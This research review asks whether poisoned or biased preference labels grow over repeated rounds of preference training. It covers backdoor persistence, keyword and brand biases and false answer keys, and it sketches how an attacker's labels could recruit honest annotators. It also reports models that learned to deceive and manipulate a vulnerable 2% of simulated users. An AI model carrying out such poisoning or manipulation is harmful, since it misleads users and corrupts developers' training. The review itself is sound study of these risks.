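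How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, though they could not explain the pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Neither test used preference labels, but the results suggest that training each new reward model on the pooled data recreates the shuffled mixture, while continuing to train an existing model on only the new rounds gives an old backdoor a chance to fade.

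According to Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from the previous round failed partly because their responses became less varied. In a poisoned pipeline, this would also leave honest annotators fewer mixed pairs on which they could correct a bias.

Restarting from the original policy worked better, but it helps against poison only if that policy is clean. If the attacker poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, as in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, every restart restores the backdoor, and each round of preference training has to suppress it again. A single stage of training on unpoisoned comparisons suppressed the backdoor, but on Qwen3 1.7B an attacker could prevent this by corrupting 1% of the comparisons with the same trigger.

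## Evidence that a bias grows when a model is trained on its own responses

Coca-Cola mentions grew rapidly in *Best-of-Venom* because the same poisoned reward model scored responses with the mention higher in every iteration. These gains accumulated, as in the odds calculation with an updated reference, so the rapid growth does not show that the bias reinforced itself.

Self-reinforcement occurs when a biased policy changes the next round's responses so that the new labels favour the bias more than the old ones did, even though the annotators' tastes are the same. Overoptimisation, which Wolf and colleagues studied, doesn't require a planted bias, because training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The two can occur together, but only self-reinforcement can keep a planted bias growing after the attacker has left and the developer has discarded the false labels.

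### Imitating the previous model

The simplest loop uses no preference labels. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, researchers gave a model a trait, had it write answers or documents, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The seven traits included sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism called "lucky". GPT-4o-mini scored each model from 1 to 100 based on its answers to 12 prompts. A trait counted as amplified if a model from the fourth cycle or later scored at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait.

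Amplification was rare, occurring in 12 of 270 trials of training on documents. In the others, the trait mostly persisted or faded. When models were trained on chat answers, amplification depended on small details. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40, but when the first model had learned from 26, the trait had nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. The researchers also repeated chat experiments in which a trait had grown. With the same first model and new random seeds for the later cycles, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they retrained the first model too, it grew in only one of 170.

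Growth usually came at the cost of coherence. One lucky model ended up writing little except emojis.

Most of these runs restarted from the original model in every cycle, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text. But the researchers also found no significant growth in a separate test of document training without restarts. There is no particular reason to expect a model that imitates its predecessor to show a trait more strongly than the predecessor did.

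### When the newest response always wins

Preference training produced much more growth. The researchers ran DPO on Qwen3 4B, with the latest model's responses as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. The first cycle used 100 pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait, and each later cycle used 40 to 160 pairs.

When each cycle continued training the previous cycle's model, the lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle, sometimes to an extreme. A mystical, effusive tone also grew strongly and misanthropy grew moderately, but a tendency to give reckless advice hardly grew. In the runs where the lucky trait grew, its early scores were close to the original model's, so a developer who tested the model after one cycle might have missed a trait that became obvious a few cycles later.

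When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. They grew only when training used a constant learning rate and many pairs, and even then they stopped growing after the second cycle.

Nobody judged the responses in this experiment. Because the newest model's response always won, any trait that had become more common than in the original model won most of the mixed pairs. Suppose the newest model shows the trait with probability $p$ and the original model with probability $p_0$. Only the winning response shows the trait with probability $p(1-p_0)$, and only the losing response does with probability $p_0(1-p)$. The labels therefore imply a reward gap of

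$$D=\log\frac{p(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p)}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

This is how far, in log-odds, the newest model has already moved from the original. The more the trait has grown, the more strongly the next labels favour it, so the loop reinforces itself, but only because the labelling rule always favours the newest model.

The same formula suggests why restarting from the original model helps. Suppose each cycle of training changes the log-odds by half of $D$. The distance from the original then grows by half in every cycle if training continues from the latest model, but halves if training restarts from the original. The table assumes that the original model shows the trait 5% of the time and that the first cycle raises this to 8%.

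| Further cycles | Continuing from the latest model | Restarting from the original |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 14% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 22% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 70% | 5.1% |

A restarted model could also show growth if each cycle changed the log-odds by more than $D$. This may be why the exception appeared only with unusually strong training, although the calculation doesn't explain why the growth then stopped.

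When the researchers took the rejected responses from the model two cycles back, the lucky trait still grew reliably. They expect the trait to grow whenever the model that writes the rejected responses shows it less than the model that writes the preferred ones.

Real annotators would favour the trait less strongly than this rule does. With the trait at 8% in the newest model and 5% in the original, the rule gives the trait 62% of the mixed pairs. If annotators chose the newer model's response only 60% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the trait, the trait would still win 52.5% of those pairs. That is about what a standing attacker with 5% of the labels achieves in the near-tie from the earlier calculations. Meta's annotators compared responses from different models, so their honest preference for a better model could have favoured any habit that model had picked up. The effect disappears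 when the same model writes both responses, because each is then equally likely to show the trait.

Overoptimisation probably also played a part. Most models stayed fairly coherent as the lucky trait grew, but three runs with weak penalties and large datasets became much less coherent. Even in a run that remained readable, sentences were much shorter on average by the fourth cycle.

### Biases that accompany better answers

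Hahm and colleagues show that labellers who judge only quality can still amplify a bias. Their initial model used a keyword in its better answers and not in its worse ones. They planted this link by training Qwen2.5 7B on 15,360 example answers, so the experiment doesn't show that false labels could create such a link. In the main experiment, the link applied mainly to prompts that contained an everyday phrase chosen as the trigger.

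GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses formed a comparison for each prompt. The table shows how often responses contained the keyword before and after training or selection. The best-of-16 tests select responses without training the policy.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO or DPO | 19% | About 100% |
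| Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best-of-16, with the link on all prompts | 45% | 97% |
| Best-of-16, with keyword answers only slightly better | 11% | 33% |
| Best-of-16, with both kinds of answer about equally good | About the same | No increase |
| PPO on a Qwen3 4B model without the link | 10% | 21% |
| PPO on a Llama 3.2 3B model without the link | 11% | 15% |

In the last two tests, the reward model learned from the first policy's comparisons, but the policy in training had no special link between keyword and quality. The bias still grew, though much less. This setup resembles training on a static dataset that another model wrote. The smaller growth suggests that a bias may grow more when the policy in training ties the bias to good answers.

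Best-of-N selection also amplified all nine of the other biases that Hahm and colleagues tested in place of the keyword, including promotion of Coca-Cola, Nike and Tesla, political propaganda, and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But in the main experiment, the answer with the keyword won 99.7% of the mixed pairs because it was nearly always the better answer.

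People made much the same choices. Hahm and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst of four responses to each of 50 prompts. The keyword appeared only in the best response in 36.05% of the 993 usable results and only in the worst in 1.31%, so the response with the keyword was preferred in 96.5% of the pairs where just one response contained it. This check covers the labels in the first round, and GPT-4.1 ranked the responses in later rounds.

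Keyword answers won 97% of the mixed pairs even in the test where they were only slightly better. Comparing the best of four responses with the worst probably exaggerated their advantage. If annotators compared two responses chosen at random, more pairs would be close in quality and keyword answers would win less often.

Ordinary overoptimisation doesn't explain these results well, because the judge's ratings of the answers rose along with the keyword's frequency. Even four outside reward models, which preferred text without the keyword when the content was similar, selected more keyword answers as $N$ increased. Training a clean reward model therefore wouldn't necessarily remove a bias from a policy whose biased answers also tend to be better.

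Reward models designed to resist misleading clues did not solve the problem either. Two of them kept the keyword rate below 70% during PPO, but the policies trained with them beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the win rate exceeded 90%, but every response ended up containing the keyword.

In a test closer to measuring a conventional poisoning rate, Hahm and colleagues took Anthropic's public data, mixed in comparisons where only the preferred response was biased, and then used best-of-N selection. The bias emerged when these comparisons made up 5% of the data, and it was about as strong as with the original biased dataset.

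### What five rounds of honest labels added

In Hahm and colleagues' five-round test, fresh labels did not stop the bias from growing in the early rounds. The test pooled the comparisons and restarted the policy each round, and each later round added 2,560 comparisons on responses from the best policy so far. The keyword spread about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, and began to slow only in the fourth.

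The published percentages make it possible to estimate what the four later rounds added.

| Where the keyword appeared | First round | Added in rounds 2 to 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only in the preferred response | 2,110 | About 480 |
| Only in the rejected response | 6 | About 0 |
| In both responses | 160 | About 9,750 |
| In neither response | 2,844 | Fewer than 10 |

In about 10,240 new comparisons, when only one response contained the keyword, the judge essentially always preferred that response. The growth therefore slowed because many pairs had the keyword in both responses, not because the judge had begun to reject it.

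The labels did not become more favourable to the keyword either, since they had already favoured it in nearly every mixed pair in the first round. The push toward the keyword was therefore strong from the start and continued from round to round, then weakened as mixed pairs became scarce. The recovery probably also depended on restarting the policy, which removed its learned tendency to use the keyword each time.

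### How a planted bias could recruit honest annotators

An attacker who can change only labels would have to create a link between the target behaviour and quality before benefiting from this effect. The attacker could do this by favouring the target only when the response is also good, which would make the false labels look more honest.

Suppose half of a model's answers about phones are good, and 30% of its answers recommend a certain manufacturer, regardless of quality. Suppose the attacker's labels then double the odds of a good answer with the recommendation, relative to every other kind of answer. Now 67% of the answers that recommend the manufacturer are good, compared with 50% of the rest.

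In the next round, honest annotators choose the better answer when the two differ in quality and choose at random otherwise. They pick the answer with the recommendation in 58% of mixed pairs, although they have no preference for the manufacturer and the attacker may have left. Even if they chose the answer without the recommendation in 60% of ties, they would still pick the one with it in 53% of mixed pairs. The bias would be reinforcing itself, because the poisoned policy would have changed how honest annotators vote.

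Whether the bias then grows depends on what the reward model learns from those votes. If it measures quality perfectly, the recommendation does not raise an answer's score, because answers of the same quality win equally often with and without it. But if a brand name is easier to detect than good advice, the reward model may use the name as a proxy for quality, and the next policy will recommend the manufacturer more often.

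The process is also self-limiting. Honest labels improve all the answers, so the quality difference between answers with and without the recommendation tends to shrink. Once nearly every answer is good, annotators with no opinion about the manufacturer choose at random again, and the bias could then stay at its new level.

Honest annotators would not reinforce every target behaviour in this way. Complying with a harmful request makes a response worse in itself, so annotators would usually vote against it. They would hardly ever vote on a backdoor with a rare trigger, for or against. A behaviour unrelated to quality gains no advantage from their votes, as in the test by Hahm and colleagues with equally good answers. In that test, the keyword appeared only in the rejected response in 9.2% of comparisons and only in the preferred response in 5.7%.

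A developer could look for the link by checking whether responses to the same prompt fall into two groups with different rewards. Hahm and colleagues' version of this check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. The trigger was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. But 56% of the flags were false alarms, partly because good and bad responses can form separate groups without any planted bias.

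### Feedback from a small share of users

Feedback from a small group of users can reinforce bad behaviour even when most users give honest feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

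The other 98% of users offered so little protection because their honest feedback stops discouraging manipulation of vulnerable users once the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose manipulation earns 1 extra point from a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. A model that manipulates everyone loses 0.96 points per user on average, while one that manipulates only vulnerable users gains 0.02.

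The vulnerable users' messages thus work much like a backdoor trigger. These users are 2% of the total, but they supply nearly all the feedback on how the model behaves towards people like them. In the earlier calculation for an everyday bias, by contrast, attackers with 2% of the labels could reverse a preference only if it was nearly tied.

The simulated users were exploitable rather than malicious, and their feedback alone is enough to explain the result, even if it did not favour manipulation more with each round. Malicious users could perhaps exploit the same weakness by consistently rewarding bad answers on one topic or to messages in one style. The model might then misbehave towards others who ask similar questions, with little effect on average user satisfaction.

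### Labels that stay unreliable

Poor labels can also make a model worse without introducing a recognisable bias. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) first trained a larger model on a smaller model's example answers, which taught it some of the smaller model's mistakes. They then ran several rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model wrote six responses per prompt, and a classifier built from the small model labelled the three pairs these formed. Training used only the 15% of labels in which the classifier was most confident.

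Across four settings that covered mathematics, database queries and instruction-following, DPO improved the model little and sometimes made it worse. In mathematics, the same starting model improved when Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier's labels with perfect ones, so repeated training on the model's own responses was not enough to cause the failure.

A weaker penalty gave better results with perfect labels, because it let the model move further from its early mistakes, but it made the model worse with the classifier's labels. Ye and colleagues attribute this decline to overoptimisation.

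That explanation is compatible with labels that bias the model by the same amount in every round. Ye and colleagues argue that errors from a small model or a hurried person tend to be systematic, so the same kind of mistake can earn rewards round after round. An attacker's labels would also be consistent, but would favour a behaviour the attacker had chosen. Detecting self-reinforcement here would require measuring whether the classifier made more errors as the policy changed.

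Ye and colleagues repeated the test with human workers, who had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. In each of two rounds, the workers supplied 1,000 comparisons of responses from a 70B model. The model improved quickly and then levelled off with a weak penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one. Performance resembled the earlier runs with reliable comparisons, so the time limit had probably not made the workers very inaccurate. The responses came only from the runs with $\beta = 0.1$, and Ye and colleagues reused the same comparisons for other values of $\beta$, so those runs had no fresh labels on their own responses.

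Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to decide whether a model's response should replace an existing example answer. It then fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the revised examples. This worked better than DPO with the same kind of unreliable labels. It might also slow an attacker down, since each round of the main experiments could replace at most 15% of the examples, but Ye and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks.

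### A false answer key over four rounds

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested errors that all favored the same answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with four rounds of DPO, using an automatic checker instead of annotators. For 20% of the problems, they replaced the correct answer in the key with 0, so the checker approved a response only if its final answer was 0. Before training, the model's average accuracy across five benchmarks was 17.9%. The table shows the results when the model wrote 2 or 16 responses per problem.

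| | 2 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy after round 1, false key | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy after round 2, false key | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy after round 3, false key | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy after round 4, false key | 12.7% | 19.1% |
| Accuracy after round 4, correct key | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Falsified problems with a matching response | 4.3% | 28.1% |

The last row fits the earlier formula for mixed pairs. If at least one of two responses matches the false answer on 4.3% of problems, each response has about a 2.2% chance of matching. At least one of sixteen independent responses would then match on about 30% of problems, close to the actual 28.1%. When an automatic checker selects the responses used for training, drawing more of them per problem makes a rare false answer much more likely to enter the training data.

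But the run with more false matches lost less accuracy. Rao and colleagues' counts of training pairs imply that about 9% of the pairs were false with 2 responses and about 15% with 16. They blame the collapse of the 2-response run on too little exploration and too few useful pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the run with the correct key had only slightly more pairs (4,221 compared with 3,722) and ended at 21.7%. The false key evidently did harm, but the share of false pairs does not predict how much accuracy a run lost.

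Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model learned to answer 0 or became worse at mathematics in some other way. Self-reinforcement would make matching responses more common from round to round, but the match rates were measured at only one point. Some of the drop in accuracy with 16 responses may be ordinary overoptimisation, because accuracy also fell with the correct key, from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth.

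### The experiment that is still missing

None of the experiments described here tests the effect of malicious annotators on a language model over several rounds of fresh preference data collection. Several come close, but each lacks an important part of that setup.

| Experiment | Fresh responses | Source of the preferences | Difference from a malicious annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* | From the latest model, usually paired with the original model's | The newest response always wins | The push is far more consistent than a few false labels |
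| Hahm and colleagues | From the best policy so far | GPT-4.1, judging quality | The initial model contains the bias, and the labels are sincere |
| Ye and colleagues | From the current policy | A small model or hurried people | The labellers have no target |
| Rao and colleagues | From the current policy | A partly false answer key | The checker can't adapt, and the false answer is always 0 |
| Fu and Xue | From the current policy | A reward model with random flips | The false labels don't favour any one behaviour |

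Wei and Zhang did choose damaging flips in every round, but they trained small image generators.

A direct test would train four copies of the same policy, with fresh labels collected on each copy's responses. One copy would face no attacker, one an attacker who stopped after the first round, and one an attacker who continued. The fourth would receive the same number of random flips. In every round, the experimenters would record how often each policy showed the target and how honest annotators voted on mixed pairs. They would also need to run the test both with and without restarts, because restarting largely kept the bias from growing in the DPO experiments.

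Honest annotators' votes would help to show why the target was spreading. If it kept spreading after the attacker had left and honest annotators favoured it more in each round, their votes would be adding to the bias. If it spread only while false labels remained in the training data and the honest votes stayed the same, those labels would be the likelier cause. If it spread just as much without an attacker, the experimenters would have to look for overoptimisation or a sincere preference among the annotators.
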